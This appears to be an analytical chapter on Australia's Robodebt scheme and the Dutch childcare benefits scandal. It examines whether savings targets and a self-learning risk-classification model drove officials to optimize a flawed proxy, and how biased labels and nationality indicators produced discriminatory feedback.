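The National Anti-Corruption Commission's 2026 findings are narrow. It described its task as deciding whether the conduct of six people, at particular moments in 2015, 2017 and 2018, was corrupt under its own Act, and it expressly did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. A minister can press hard for savings and fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so its conclusion about Morrison is compatible with what the Royal Commission found about the drive for savings. Its conclusion about Campbell is harder to reconcile with the Royal Commission's finding that she knew the submission would mislead Cabinet. But that disagreement is about what she knew and whether her conduct was corrupt, and nobody has seriously disputed that the government wanted the savings.

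### Whether the results changed the scheme

Under the four-question test, someone who wanted the money counts as an optimizer only if results also changed their later choices. Human Services had results to learn from almost at once. In May and June 2015, it tested the manual version of the process on 1,000 people and then on another 1,600. About 60 percent did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Since the department averaged the income of anyone who did not reply, about 60 percent of the planned reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably wrong.

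The effect of this on savings is less obvious than its effect on accuracy. People who do not answer get a debt by default, which raises the total on paper, but someone who never saw the letter may be hard to collect from. An organization guided by savings would have wanted to know which effect was larger. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell, but a November 2015 email recorded Withnell's advice that it would not go to her. The Royal Commission thought that either she had heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or officials were afraid to give her bad news. The first extension of the scheme followed in the mid-year budget update.

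It is doubtful that the government based the second extension on results, though it is the best candidate for such a decision because it came in December 2016, after the minister had been hearing for a year about record numbers of reviews and successful savings. Officials had drawn up the proposals earlier that year, and the governing parties had used them in their promises for the election of 2 July. The online system did not go live until 11 July, so the government had promised to expand the scheme before the online version had produced any savings. Figures from the interim manual process, which had been running for a year, may have encouraged the government, but the reason the Royal Commission gives is the mistaken assumption about old discrepancies.

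The changes of 2017 had a different cause, most likely bad publicity. After the wave of complaints in December 2016 and early 2017, Tudge put back a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging. From February to August 2017, the department also suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. The Royal Commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted a better system, and found that he also wanted to save face. Both changes slowed reviews and reduced the number of debts, at least for a time.

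By then it was becoming clear that the scheme would never reach the promised savings. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the clumsier parts, and the consultants nearly finished a report on the scheme's deficiencies. According to the Royal Commission, Campbell decided that they should not deliver it. The scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

During those years the government did add ways of getting people to pay. It began charging interest on more kinds of debt, and in June 2018 the new Minister for Human Services, Michael Keenan, approved a proposal to stop people with debts from leaving the country, adding, "We can go harder with this measure." These measures look more like optimizing than anything else in the later history, but the decision to charge interest dated from the mid-year update of 2015, before there was a shortfall to respond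 to, and nothing in the Royal Commission's account connects the travel bans with disappointing returns. Both measures put pressure on people to pay but did not change how cases were chosen or debts were calculated, which is where most of the forecast had gone wrong.

The end came in 2019 for legal reasons, after the Solicitor-General's advice. No one closed the scheme because it was losing money.

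### Proxy, aim or forecast

The people who made the main decisions seem to have treated correct payment more as a justification for the savings than as their purpose. If they had wanted to pay people the right amount and used savings as a proxy for that, they would have wanted to know how good the proxy was. The department had a direct comparison showing that almost all the averaged debts differed from the hand-calculated ones, but it went ahead, and two years later it had still not estimated how many debts would be too high or too low. Tudge publicly praised the system for its contribution to the government's "fraud and non-compliance savings goals", although the Royal Commission found that he knew fraud was a very small part of the problem. Some officials may have seen savings as a proxy for correct payment, since those who believed averaging was sound could sincerely have assumed that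 each discrepancy was an overpayment and each debt a correction.

The Royal Commission's evidence points instead to savings as the real aim. But the scheme lost money, and those in charge showed little curiosity about whether it was making any. A government that simply wanted as much money as possible would have kept the pilot brief from disappearing, read the consultants' report and dropped the weakest cases once staff costs rose. Incompetence could explain some of this, but it is a less convincing explanation of why so much of the missing information was unwelcome.

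The difficulty is smaller if the aim was the forecast saving in the budget. A forecast saving is useful to a government as soon as it appears in the budget papers, because it can offset other spending and bring a balanced budget closer on paper, years before anyone knows how much the measure will collect. Abandoning the scheme after that means finding the same amount somewhere else. On this reading, ministers chose Robodebt for its forecast, and officials then defended the forecast. This would explain why the submission hid the legal problem, why senior staff cited budget targets as a reason to keep the scheme as it was, and why bad news repeatedly failed to reach anyone who could act on it.

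The department did count its reviews closely, and it reported savings to the minister in 2016. But there is no evidence that anyone made a decision differently because the actual savings were too low. Strong evidence to the contrary would be that Human Services changed which cases it selected after a shortfall, or that Finance demanded more money from the scheme when the returns came in.

On the four-question test, the ministers had options and scored them by forecast savings and political damage, but they did not adjust the scheme in response to the savings it produced. They made one choice based on forecasts, extended it twice on the same faulty reasoning, and then persisted. That falls short of optimizing the actual savings, although anyone who counts a single well-informed choice between forecasts as optimization will disagree. Goodhart's law in its usual sense doesn't fit the relationship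 between savings and correct payment either. The averaged debts were already a poor guide to what people owed in 2014, before any savings target depended on them, so pressure to meet a target could not have weakened the relationship much.

The law fits better when applied to the number of reviews, which stood in for savings. When staff chose the 20,000 riskiest files each year and checked them by hand, doing more reviews did bring in more money. The budget then required hundreds of thousands of reviews, and managers pushed the number up during 2016 by reviewing files that were less and less likely to contain a debt. In the second half of that year, about 80 percent of the first letters led to a debt once the department had finished the review. Under the 2017 version of the process, about 52 percent did. Because the process had changed, the fall can't be attributed to weaker cases alone, and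 both percentages include debts that weren't genuine. But the law still fits, because managers pushed up a measure that had once tracked savings, and the reviews continued long after they had stopped covering their costs.

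## The Dutch savings target for checking benefit claims

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, agreed that the savings from extra checks on benefit claims would cover their cost. The Dutch government has admitted that in 2015 and again in 2018, the authority adjusted the number of claims it selected for checking because it would otherwise have missed its savings target. There is no evidence that a shortfall in savings ever changed how Australian officials chose their cases.

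### How the checks were to pay for themselves

The tax authority pays allowances for childcare, rent and health insurance, among others. In 2013 it was paying about €12 billion a year to 6.9 million applicants, in monthly advances that usually began before anyone could check the claim. If it found that it had paid too much, it asked for the money back, sometimes two years later. The advances reached people quickly but were easy to abuse. In the spring of 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected rent and healthcare allowances using fake addresses, and the government promised more checks before payment.

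In *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2020), State Secretary Van Huffelen answers questions from Leijten, a member of parliament, and explains how the government funded those checks. The extra work would cost €25 million a year at the tax authority and €8 million at the Interior Ministry, part of it for municipalities, whose address records help to detect fraud. The money came from the budgets for the childcare and rent allowances, because the ministries responsible expected to spend less on wrong claims. If the savings fell below €33 million a year, the tax authority had to compensate those ministries.

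The idea came partly from those ministries. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how in May 2013 a senior official at Social Affairs, Maarten Camps, urged the head of the tax authority, Peter Veld, to strengthen checks on benefits as well as on taxes. Camps's ministry suggested a business case to raise extra money from the allowances. Veld told the inquiry that he preferred to fund new tasks with extra revenue because the alternative was dismissing staff. Of the €25 million, €16.5 million came from the childcare budget.

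The Belastingdienst's plan, *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (22 August 2013), contains five measures. The authority would normally refuse advances to people it did not yet know, people without a current address, and people whose municipality had doubts about where they lived. It would check that applicants for the healthcare allowance had health insurance before paying them. It would also use a self-learning risk model to select suspicious claims for manual checks. Officials expected the five measures to affect 251,000 claims a year. The model accounted for 120,000 of these, the midpoint of an estimated range of 40,000 to 200,000.

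| € million | 2014 | 2015 | Each year from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected savings | 245.6 | 234.6 | 122.8 |
| Costs | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Net saving | 212.6 | 201.6 | 89.8 |

The savings look higher in the first two years only because of timing. If the authority blocks a wrong payment of €100 in 2014, it spends €100 less that year. Without the check, it would have paid the €100, asked for it back in 2016 and, the officials assumed, recovered half. From 2016 onwards, the loss of those repayments reduces the savings.

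In a normal year, savings could fall almost three-quarters short of the €122.8 million forecast before the tax authority had to compensate the other ministries. The benefits office, the part of the authority that ran the allowances, monitored its results against an even lower figure of €25 million a year.

That €25 million is separate from the €25 million a year that the government expected the Social Affairs and Employment (Stricter Enforcement and Sanctions) Act to bring in from the childcare allowance. The act, which took effect in January 2013, was meant to raise the money through tighter checks and heavier penalties. Several witnesses told the House of Representatives inquiry that the act gave nobody a financial incentive to be stricter about childcare, and Lodewijk Asscher, then Minister of Social Affairs, said that he had much bigger problems at the time than €25 million. The tax side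 of the authority had its own business case. According to *Intensivering toezicht en invordering bij de Belastingdienst*, it received about €150 million a year from 2013 to generate extra tax revenue.

### What could raise the yield

The savings counted under the business case, called the yield, were an estimate. Officials assumed that without the new measures they would still have discovered the wrong claims after the end of the year and asked for the money back, but would have recovered only half of it. Blocking a wrong payment of €4,000 therefore counted as saving €2,000.

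The expected yield was the number of claims stopped, multiplied by the average allowance, the hit rate (the share of selected claims that officials then judged to be wrong), and the share of the money that the authority could not have recovered later. For childcare, officials expected to stop about 77,700 claims with an average value of €4,000. With a hit rate of 40 percent and an unrecoverable share of 50 percent, the expected yield was about €62 million, roughly half of the total.

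The Belastingdienst also calculated what would happen if its assumptions were wrong.

| Assumption | Net saving per year |
|---|---|
| 120,000 claims selected by risk, 40% hit rate | About €90 million |
| Hit rate of 30% | About €60 million |
| Hit rate of 50% | About €120 million |
| 40,000 claims selected | About €50 million |
| 200,000 claims selected | About €130 million |
| 40,000 claims selected, hit rate of 30% | About €30 million |

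Raising the hit rate by ten percentage points was worth about €30 million a year. Each extra claim selected for checking was worth about €500 on average, even though officials expected most of the selected claims to be correct. By the same formula, an extra claim for childcare allowance was worth €800, one for rent allowance €400 and one for healthcare allowance €120.

An office that cared only about the yield would therefore have concentrated on childcare, but it is unclear whether this one did. The benefits office said that the size of the allowance was not a criterion in its risk model, according to *Omzien in verwondering 2* (2020), the final report of the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, an advisory committee chaired by J.P.H. Donner. When Leijten asked whether people with large allowances had faced tougher treatment because of the minimum amount, Van Huffelen did not answer directly,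 but replied that the measures mainly moved regular checks to an earlier date.

The hit rate can rise because the model gets better at finding wrong claims or because officials judge the same claims more strictly. In a pilot between April and June 2013, it rose from 30 percent to more than 85 percent, and officials attributed this to learning from each month's results. They budgeted for a hit rate of only 40 percent in the full plan because it covered more claims and selected them differently. The Belastingdienst's internal *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (2017) put the actual rate at between 70 and 90 percent for the high-risk claims.

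Despite the model's high hit rate, the checks saved less than the business case implied, because officials had budgeted as if every wrong claim were wrong in full. The Donner committee reported that between 2014 and 2019 officials lowered 62 percent of the claims the model selected, by an average of 45.2 percent. That amounts to a cut of about 28 percent of the money claimed, compared with the 40 percent in the business case.

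The unrecoverable share was the weakest assumption. In 2013 the authority failed to recover about 10 percent of all the money it tried to reclaim. Officials assumed 50 percent for the blocked claims because they expected more of them to be fraudulent, and they described this as cautious. At 10 percent, the expected savings would have been about €25 million a year, less than the cost of the checks. The true share was probably in between, since the 2017 evaluation found that on average 32 percent of the corrected money that people still had to repay went unpaid. Nobody could measure the share directly, because the checks had prevented the debts in question.

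### What counted as a saving

When it calculated the yield from its checks, the benefits office counted only money it had not yet paid out. Van Huffelen explained that the yield did not include money demanded back after a check showed that a family had already received too much. She added that the monitoring left out fines, although the business case had included some.

Many parents received demands to repay a whole year's childcare allowance because of a small mistake, but these demands added nothing to the yield, however large they were. This is hard to reconcile with the popular description of a system that made money by taking it back from parents. The yield was a sensible measure in one respect, because a family that never receives an advance it isn't entitled to won't have to repay it later. Van Huffelen used this argument to defend the early checks.

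The yield was less sensible in how it treated mistakes that had cost the applicant money. Officials raised about 8 percent of the claims they had selected as high-risk, because the applicant was entitled to more, but they did not subtract these increases from the yield. Suppose officials check two claims, lowering one by €1,000 and raising the other by €1,000. The state spends the same as before and both families get the right amount, yet the yield rises by €500. The second check adds nothing to the yield, although it took just as much staff time and would be equally valuable to an office that wanted to pay people correctly.

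The yield also depended on the date of the check, because it included only payments due in the rest of the calendar year. Suppose a family claims €4,000 for the year and is entitled to nothing. If officials stop the claim before the first payment, the yield is €2,000. If they stop it after eight monthly payments, only €1,333 remains unpaid, and the yield is about €667. The €2,667 the family has already received becomes a debt. By 2018, officials had concluded that this rule gave the wrong incentive, since a check late in the year could still ensure that the next year's advance was right.

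### The adjustments of 2015 and 2018

Leijten asked whether the benefits office had worked with a minimum amount that it had to reach no matter what. Van Huffelen replied that in 2015 and 2018 officials had adjusted the number of claims selected as high-risk because they would otherwise have missed the intended yield for one or more of the allowances. Her explanation makes little sense unless they selected more claims, though she did not say so outright. She added that the resulting number, about 33,000, was still below the 40,000 to 200,000 in the business case.

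This is the strongest evidence of optimization in either country. It comes from the government, which had reason to play down the role of the target, and it describes each part of the process. Officials could choose how many claims to check, judged the result by the yield, and changed the number when the yield looked too low. The manager in the invented housing office did something similar by lowering the threshold each month to reach a quota of demands. The risk model ranked the claims, but the management of the benefits office was the optimizer because it decided how far down the ranking to go.

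Van Huffelen did not say how many claims officials added, so the adjustments may have been small. She pointed out that the office handled fewer claims than planned, partly because it lacked the staff. Two adjustments in about five years also suggest that the yield was one concern among several. The target also limited the pressure, as the quota did in the invented example. Once the savings reached €33 million a year, the tax authority owed no compensation and gained nothing under the agreement by saving more.

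The teams were also under pressure to complete more cases. According to the 2017 evaluation by the Belastingdienst, the specialist teams were behind on production in November 2014, and managers told them to spend fewer hours on cases from the CAF, the authority's team against suspected organizers of fraud, and more on the high-risk claims from the model. When productivity was still too low in the first half of 2015, team leaders had to stop reviewing all of a person's allowances together and check only the one that the model had flagged. The evaluators could not establish how that decision came about. They concluded that the office focused mainly on the quantity of checks and that this affected their quality.

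These were production targets, and the evaluators did not connect them with the €25 million. But they are also evidence that management adjusted its choices after disappointing figures. In this case, the production target drew staff away from CAF cases. CAF investigations led the authority to stop the allowances of whole groups of parents, so this complicates the idea that targets caused the worst of the scandal.

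The clearest harm from the savings target dates from the end of 2018. According to the House of Representatives inquiry, in the last months of that year the benefits office assigned staff who should have been handling objections to carry out checks instead, so that it could complete the business case. Agaath Cleyndert became director of the office in December, and on her second day she had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

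An objection is a formal complaint that a decision is wrong. The people who had to wait were telling the authority that it had made a mistake about their money, so hearing their objections was part of paying the right amount. But a successful objection could not add to the yield. For comparison, the official figure for objections to final decisions in 2018 was about 29,300. Backlogs also had other causes. The office missed its own standard for answering objections on time in 2015 and 2016. Van Huffelen blamed a shortage of staff and a surge in objections after the office sped up its final decisions.

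### Whether the yield was a target

The government's main defense is that the yield had no formal force inside the tax authority. According to Van Huffelen, from 2014 onwards neither the €25 million nor the €33 million was part of the authority's management agreements or performance indicators, and the benefits office's share of the authority's budget did not depend on the yield it measured. By contrast, the authority did have performance indicators for the money it gained by correcting certain tax returns, and its investigation service had agreed to collect €128.3 million a year in connection with extra anti-fraud funding.

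However, officials can treat a number as a target even if it is in nobody's contract. Gerard Blankestijn, the director of the benefits office when the business case began, told the House of Representatives inquiry that the ministries wanted their money back. Asked whether anyone had held him to account for this, he said he had covered it in his regular progress reports until he left. The inquiry concluded that the directorate ran the organization according to the business case until 2019. It also found that the business case was still binding under Cleyndert, and the postponed objections support this.

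Van Huffelen gave a second set of answers on the same day in April 2020, published as Leijten and Van Huffelen (2020), *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister-President*. She wrote in them that the yields estimated in such analyses only gave an idea of what to expect and were not targets as such. But in the first set she had written that the compensation agreement turned the budgeted amount into a target, which she considered undesirable. The two statements are compatible if she meant that the €122.8 million was only a forecast, and that the much smaller amount needed to cover the costs became a target because the tax authority had guaranteed it. Her answers do not mention the authority ever paying compensation.

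Neither of the senior politicians who testified defended hard targets. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance when officials drew up the business case, said he knew it existed but not that the benefits office would carry it out in this way. He thought the business case was fine unless people regarded it as a target, which would make it a perverse incentive. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, said that business cases were the limit of what he found acceptable in tackling fraud and that hard targets were unwise. He was answering a question about another minister's plans for targets across the government, and he conceded that those plans almost sounded like targets when read aloud.

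Their testimony is good evidence of what they thought of targets, but weak evidence of what the benefits office did. Weekers resigned in January 2014, before either adjustment, and both men had an interest in distancing themselves from the scandal. Rutte had also chaired a ministerial committee which confirmed that new anti-fraud measures should have business cases. The committee's support for business cases made this way of funding checks look normal, although it did not specifically discuss the benefits office's approach.

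The Donner committee made the harshest criticism in March 2020. It said that during the budget cuts of 2012 to 2015, the government often expected extra enforcement staff to earn back their own cost, and it called this a completely improper incentive, above all for benefits. The committee argued that an official who has to top up his salary with the fines he imposes is corrupt, and that funding an organization this way produces "a form of moral corruption". The organization then has an interest in cutting as many benefits as possible to avoid a deficit.

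The comparison with a corrupt official is persuasive about the direction of the incentive but exaggerates its strength, because the benefits office only had to reach a fixed amount. The committee also reasoned from how the funding worked, without showing that officials had acted on the incentive. Evidence that they had came a few weeks later, when Van Huffelen disclosed the adjustments of 2015 and 2018. In her second set of answers, she accepted the committee's verdict and acknowledged that the funding method was not based on scientific advice.

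### Why the monitoring stopped

In 2018 the tax authority reported that it would not reach €25 million that year. Van Huffelen gave two related explanations. The checks were stopping more wrong claims at the outset, which reduced the measurable yield, and the claims officials selected led to a correction less often than before.

If this is right, the yield had stopped being a good measure of success. When people make fewer mistakes in their claims, there are fewer wrong payments to block, so a benefits office that prevents errors well will eventually see its yield fall. If the office treats that fall as a shortfall and selects more claims, it makes matters worse. The additional claims rank lower for risk, so a larger share of them is likely to be correct, and under the business case an applicant could wait up to three months for a check, with a possible extension of another three. Goodhart's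 law fits this part fairly well. At first the yield roughly tracked the prevention of wrong payments, but later the effort to maintain it took staff away from handling objections and probably delayed payments to people who were entitled to them.

It is harder to say how much the pressure itself contributed. Selecting more claims in 2018 would have lowered the hit rate even if applicants were making as many mistakes as before, and Van Huffelen gave no annual figures that could separate this effect from a fall in mistakes. The postponed objections are documented, but the extra delay to claims that were correct is inferred from how the checks worked.

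Officials from the Ministry of Finance and the ministries responsible for the allowances jointly decided to stop monitoring the yield, and monitoring ended in early 2019. The results had been disappointing, and the officials had concluded that the method wrongly favored checks early in the year. The tax authority kept the extra funding, which the ministries had transferred permanently. When Leijten asked whether the government should look for fraud even when the search costs more than it brings in, Van Huffelen agreed and said this was why the office no longer worked with a business case.

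## The Dutch risk-classification model

The Dutch risk-classification model produced the ranking from which officials took the claims they checked to reach the yield. It was the only part of the two scandals that learned from data. Robodebt's calculation applied a fixed formula, whereas the Dutch model changed as staff gave it new examples of correct and incorrect claims. The benefits office ran it every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on claims for childcare and rent allowance. The model scored each claim but did not decide whether anyone was entitled to money, and staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand.

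### How the office built it

*Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of a second, broader inquiry by the House of Representatives, gives the fullest account of the model's origins. In 2012 the office asked three consultancies how it could check claims before paying them. It chose Deloitte, whose task, according to the office's director, was to build a self-learning model. Managers approved a pilot on 16 April 2013. Five days later a television program broke the story of the Bulgarian gang, and the head of the tax authority and two benefits managers decided to speed things up. Between 27 and 30 April, staff finished the model, tested it and put it into use. They did not write a functional design or assess privacy risks.

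In July 2010, an official suggested ranking large claims with a table of hand-chosen points: 10 for a foreign nationality, 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one, 5 for being a single parent and minus 50 for having assets. In the 2013 model, staff still chose the indicators, the characteristics that the software could use, but the software now calculated how much each one counted.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament of 26 November, explains how the model worked. The first examples were mostly claims that staff had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The software searched for indicators and cut-off values that separated the two groups. For instance, if families living more than 10 kilometres from their childcare had made more mistakes, it could set a cut-off at that distance and raise the score of claims beyond it.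 The more clearly an indicator separated incorrect claims from correct ones, the more it added to the score, though some values lowered the score. When staff added new examples, the weights changed, and indicators that no longer helped were dropped.

| Allowance | Some of the indicators |
|---|---|
| Childcare | Income, debts to the benefits office, having a partner, number and ages of children, type of childcare, distance from home to childcare |
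| Rent | Rent, floor area per person, income, number of moves, backdated claims, whether the rent was divisible by 10 |
| Both | The applicant's own contribution to the cost, Dutch nationality (yes or no), age of the citizen service number |

Official documents call the model self-learning but do not name the algorithm. The ministry gave the inquiry the program files for "scorecards", a format that lenders also use to turn an applicant's characteristics into points. A second letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 8 December 2021), adds that the indicators could strengthen or weaken one another. For example, two people registered at one address could be a single parent and a child, or two adults with no child living there, which is unusual for someone claiming childcare. The model therefore linked the number of residents to the number of children.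 The ministry also acknowledged that the model found correlations and that nobody established causes beforehand.

### From the score to the check

Before each monthly payment, the model gave every draft decision a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff received the highest-scoring claims, and how many they received depended mainly on how many they had time to check. If a selected claim was new, the office paid nothing until the check was over, which sometimes took months. If it was a request for an increase, the office kept paying the old amount in the meantime.

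According to the November letter from Ministerie van Financiën, the staff who checked claims did not know a claim's score or why they had received it. That should have kept a high score from influencing their verdict. But Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's work instruction *Behandelvoorschrift 'Risicoselectie* (June 2014) begins by explaining that these claims are considered risky, and it describes how claims from risk selection and claims from unknown applicants arrived in separate bundles. Staff following this instruction knew that a claim was under suspicion, even if they did not know which indicators had caused it.

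### The hit rate in the pilot

According to the business case, the hit rate rose from 30 percent in April 2013 to more than 85 percent in June, while officials retuned the model every month. In the same document, the Belastingdienst reported that about 80 percent of the advances stopped up to the end of June had been stopped rightly.

Both figures could be true. A hit rate of 30 percent in April and 85 percent in May and June would average 80 percent if one in eleven claims came from April. April may well have had few claims, because the office only began using the model on the last weekend of that month. The two percentages may also measure different things, since one describes the reliability of the selection and the other describes advances that officials had stopped. The business case does not give the counts needed to check.

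The rise in the hit rate is weak evidence that the model improved that much. Officials changed their working methods every month along with the model, and staff who demand more proof will reject more claims. There is also no hit rate for randomly chosen claims from the same months. A hit rate of 85 percent would be much less impressive if staff would have rejected half of those claims than if they would have rejected one in twenty.

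### Whether silence counted as a hit

The business case used the slogan "No show, no money" to mean that selected applicants who did not come to the counter or supply proof would not receive an advance. It does not explain how officials judged claims from people who never replied. If officials treated silence as proof against the claim, the hit rate partly measured how many people failed to respond. It cannot be established whether they did so in the 2013 pilot, and the later official analysis excludes that year because its records are incomplete.

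Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* covers 92,882 manual checks that staff made from 2014 to 2019 after the model selected a case. Staff stopped the allowance in 39 percent of them, lowered it in 27 percent, left it unchanged in 27 percent and raised it in 6 percent. They asked for evidence by letter in 66,239 cases and received none in 28,212 of these, or 43 percent. The law required them to send a reminder before stopping an allowance, but in more than two-thirds of the stops they had sent a letter and no reminder.

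Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) examined individual files, including 100 childcare claims that staff had stopped after the model selected them. Staff had sent a letter in 92 of these cases and had not received a full reply in 88. They sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88. A stop in this group therefore usually meant that papers were missing, and much less often that staff had read the papers and found a false statement.

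Some people who did not reply must have had no right to the money, and a fraudster has good reason to ignore such a letter. But staff also stopped the allowances of many people who were entitled to something. Of the 92,882 checks, 64,893 concerned people who received an allowance in the final settlement for that year, so at most 27,989 concerned people who received nothing. Staff stopped 36,250 allowances, so at least 8,261 of those stops affected people entitled to part or all of a year's allowance. Not all of these stops were mistakes, because a person can lose the right to an allowance partway through a year.

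Objections also suggest that many decisions were wrong. Of the 600 childcare claims in the file study that the model had selected, 67 applicants objected or asked for a review, and officials accepted the challenge in 46 cases. People with a good case are more likely to object, so this success rate can't be applied to applicants who did neither.

### How suspicious checks can train a model

The results of these checks became the "correct" or "incorrect" labels from which the model learned. According to the December letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, staff who found that information was missing, or that a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid, could mark the whole claim as unjustified. If staff passed that verdict on unchanged, the software could not distinguish a parent who had lost a receipt from one who had claimed for a child who did not exist.

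Such labels can produce suspicion even if staff treat everyone alike. Suppose the office checks 1,000 long-settled families and 1,000 recent immigrants, and 100 claims in each group are actually wrong. Staff send everyone the same letter in Dutch and mark a claim as wrong if no papers arrive.

| | Long-settled families | Recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Really wrong | 100 | 100 |
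| Correct, but no papers arrived | 50 | 200 |
| Marked as wrong | 150 | 300 |

A model trained on these labels will rate recent immigrants as twice as risky as long-settled families. The next month it selects mostly immigrants, staff send them the same letter, and about 30 percent of the claims again count as wrong. The hit rate is double what it would be if staff checked only settled families, but the checks find no more real mistakes than before. Officials who judge the model by its hit rate will conclude that it works.

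Checking one group more often does not by itself distort the result. If the labels are accurate, extra checks give the model a better estimate of how often that group makes mistakes, and the estimate can fall as well as rise. A separate problem is that the model learns little about groups that staff rarely check. Monique van de Bospoort, the office's deputy director, told the 2024 inquiry that a poorly developed model can leave an office fishing in only a small part of the pond. The office sometimes applied the standard remedy of checking randomly chosen claims and using them as examples. But random selection does not correct bad labels. In the invented example, immigrants chosen at random would be just as likely to lose their allowance for not answering a letter.

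Some of the labels also came from checks on people the authority already suspected. When staff built the model in 2013, they included checked cases from the forerunner of the FSV, the authority's register of fraud signals, in the training data. The office also kept a watch list, which included about half of the people it had registered in the FSV. The ministry could not explain why the office listed some and not others. Staff checked every claim or change by a person on the watch list, and the verdicts became training examples for as long as the model was in use.

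In February 2014 the authority decided to add the CAF team's files to the sources for risk selection. If officials used the verdicts in those files as training labels, the model learned from investigations that treated whole groups of parents as suspects. But officials could also have used the files to select claims directly or to supply an indicator, and there is no evidence of which they did. *Risicoselectie bron data*, a technical description from April 2014, covers a list of blocked childcare registrations that intelligence analysts supplied for risk selection, but it does not connect the list with CAF.

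The model's risk scores certainly reached the staff who screened cases for CAF investigations. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that CAF investigations at the benefits office had not used the model, but had to correct this four months later. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reports that a screening team, which helped to decide when to open a CAF investigation, had added the scores to its assessments. Because the scores were based partly on earlier suspicions, those suspicions could help to justify a new investigation.

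### Nationality

The model's best-known indicator recorded whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Someone with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch, but someone with only foreign nationalities received a higher risk score. Officials included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud, and because in their experience people without Dutch nationality found it harder to apply and made more mistakes. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned its use. After the office explained the indicator, he accepted that its design was not discriminatory but warned that its effects could be discriminatory.

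In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority went further, finding that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive methods were available. A person does not need to be Dutch to receive an allowance. In 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to the Tweede Kamer, the fine covered the use of the indicator for childcare claims from March 2016 to October 2018. It also covered the tax authority's retention of records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and its use of nationality to search for organized fraud.

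The ministry said that foreign nationality alone could never cause a claim to be selected, and that the indicator's influence shrank every year as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted much, and from the rent model after April 2019. If this account is right, it is evidence against the simplest kind of feedback, in which every round of checks makes a group look worse.

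However, the group may have been just as likely to be selected even as the weight fell, because the indicators overlapped and one could make up for a lower weight on another. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which reveals roughly how long an immigrant has lived in the Netherlands. The office's documentation gave that as its purpose, but the ministry did not draw attention to it until April 2022. By then the ministry had compared about 79,000 people whom staff had checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone who received an allowance, and found that people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked.

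### Low incomes and the 2024 inquiry

In the same comparison, single people and people on low incomes were overrepresented among those selected. For childcare, the annex *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* shows that 86 percent of all recipients had a partner, but only 23 percent of those selected did. The average welfare benefit was €123 among all recipients and €1,172 among those selected.

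The ministry explained this partly by saying that people with low incomes receive the largest allowances. That would make their repayments larger, but it is a less convincing reason for more frequent errors, and the model predicted whether a claim was wrong. The parents' own contribution may be a more direct explanation. The model gave higher scores to people who paid a small contribution, because staff had found more mistakes among them. These were mostly poorer parents, and staff could reject a whole claim if part of the contribution was missing. The ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias.

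The Tweede Kamer inquiry placed the model among several systems of risk-based checks that had the same faults. The office had not shown that its indicators were statistically relevant to fraud, did not correct the results for bias, and violated people's rights to equal treatment and privacy. In the inquiry's view, repeatedly selecting the same groups strengthened a feedback loop of confirmation bias. A rule that sent claims for more than €20,000 a year to staff had a similar effect, because those claims came mostly from parents with the lowest incomes.

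The first of these criticisms is disputed. The ministry said that in 2013 staff tested whether the indicators separated correct from incorrect claims, and used only those that did. The two accounts may differ because the model's purpose was unclear. An indicator can predict mistakes well without predicting fraud, and the inquiry found that officials had confused the two.

The finding about feedback is plausible but unproven. The ministry could supply only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and no results from individual runs, so the inquiry could not reconstruct how the model worked. The evidence is stronger that people stayed under suspicion after a check. Staff could mark a person for special handling, which sent every later claim or change to a manual check. In the file study by Dienst Toeslagen, they did this in 233 of 600 childcare cases selected by the model, compared with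 186 of 600 selected by the office because the allowance was high. But the later checks rarely led to new demands for evidence.

### Which parts were optimizers

The four-question test has to be applied separately to fitting the model's weights, scoring the claims and choosing the examples, because these were different activities.

| | Learning algorithm | Finished model | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
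| Options | Weights and cut-off values | None | Indicators, examples, strictness of checks, number of claims |
| What scored them | How well they separated claims marked correct from claims marked wrong | Nothing | Mainly the hit rate and the yield |
| Did results change later choices? | Yes, whenever staff retrained it | No | Yes, monthly in the pilot and less regularly afterwards |

Unlike Robodebt's code, the learning algorithm passes the first three questions, but it optimized agreement with the labels. The ministry's description contains no term for money saved, and wrong claims for €500 and €15,000 got the same label. A welfare office with no savings target could have used the same algorithm. Once staff had fitted the model, it applied the same weights to every claim until they fitted it again, so the finished model was not an optimizer.

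Officials also optimized the proxy, at least during the pilot, when they monitored the hit rate to improve the selection. Later they were less attentive. Deloitte warned in a 2016 presentation that the office did not retrain the model regularly and did not understand the scores well, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's claim that the model was constantly in development. Officials also set the number of claims staff checked, and twice changed it to protect the yield.

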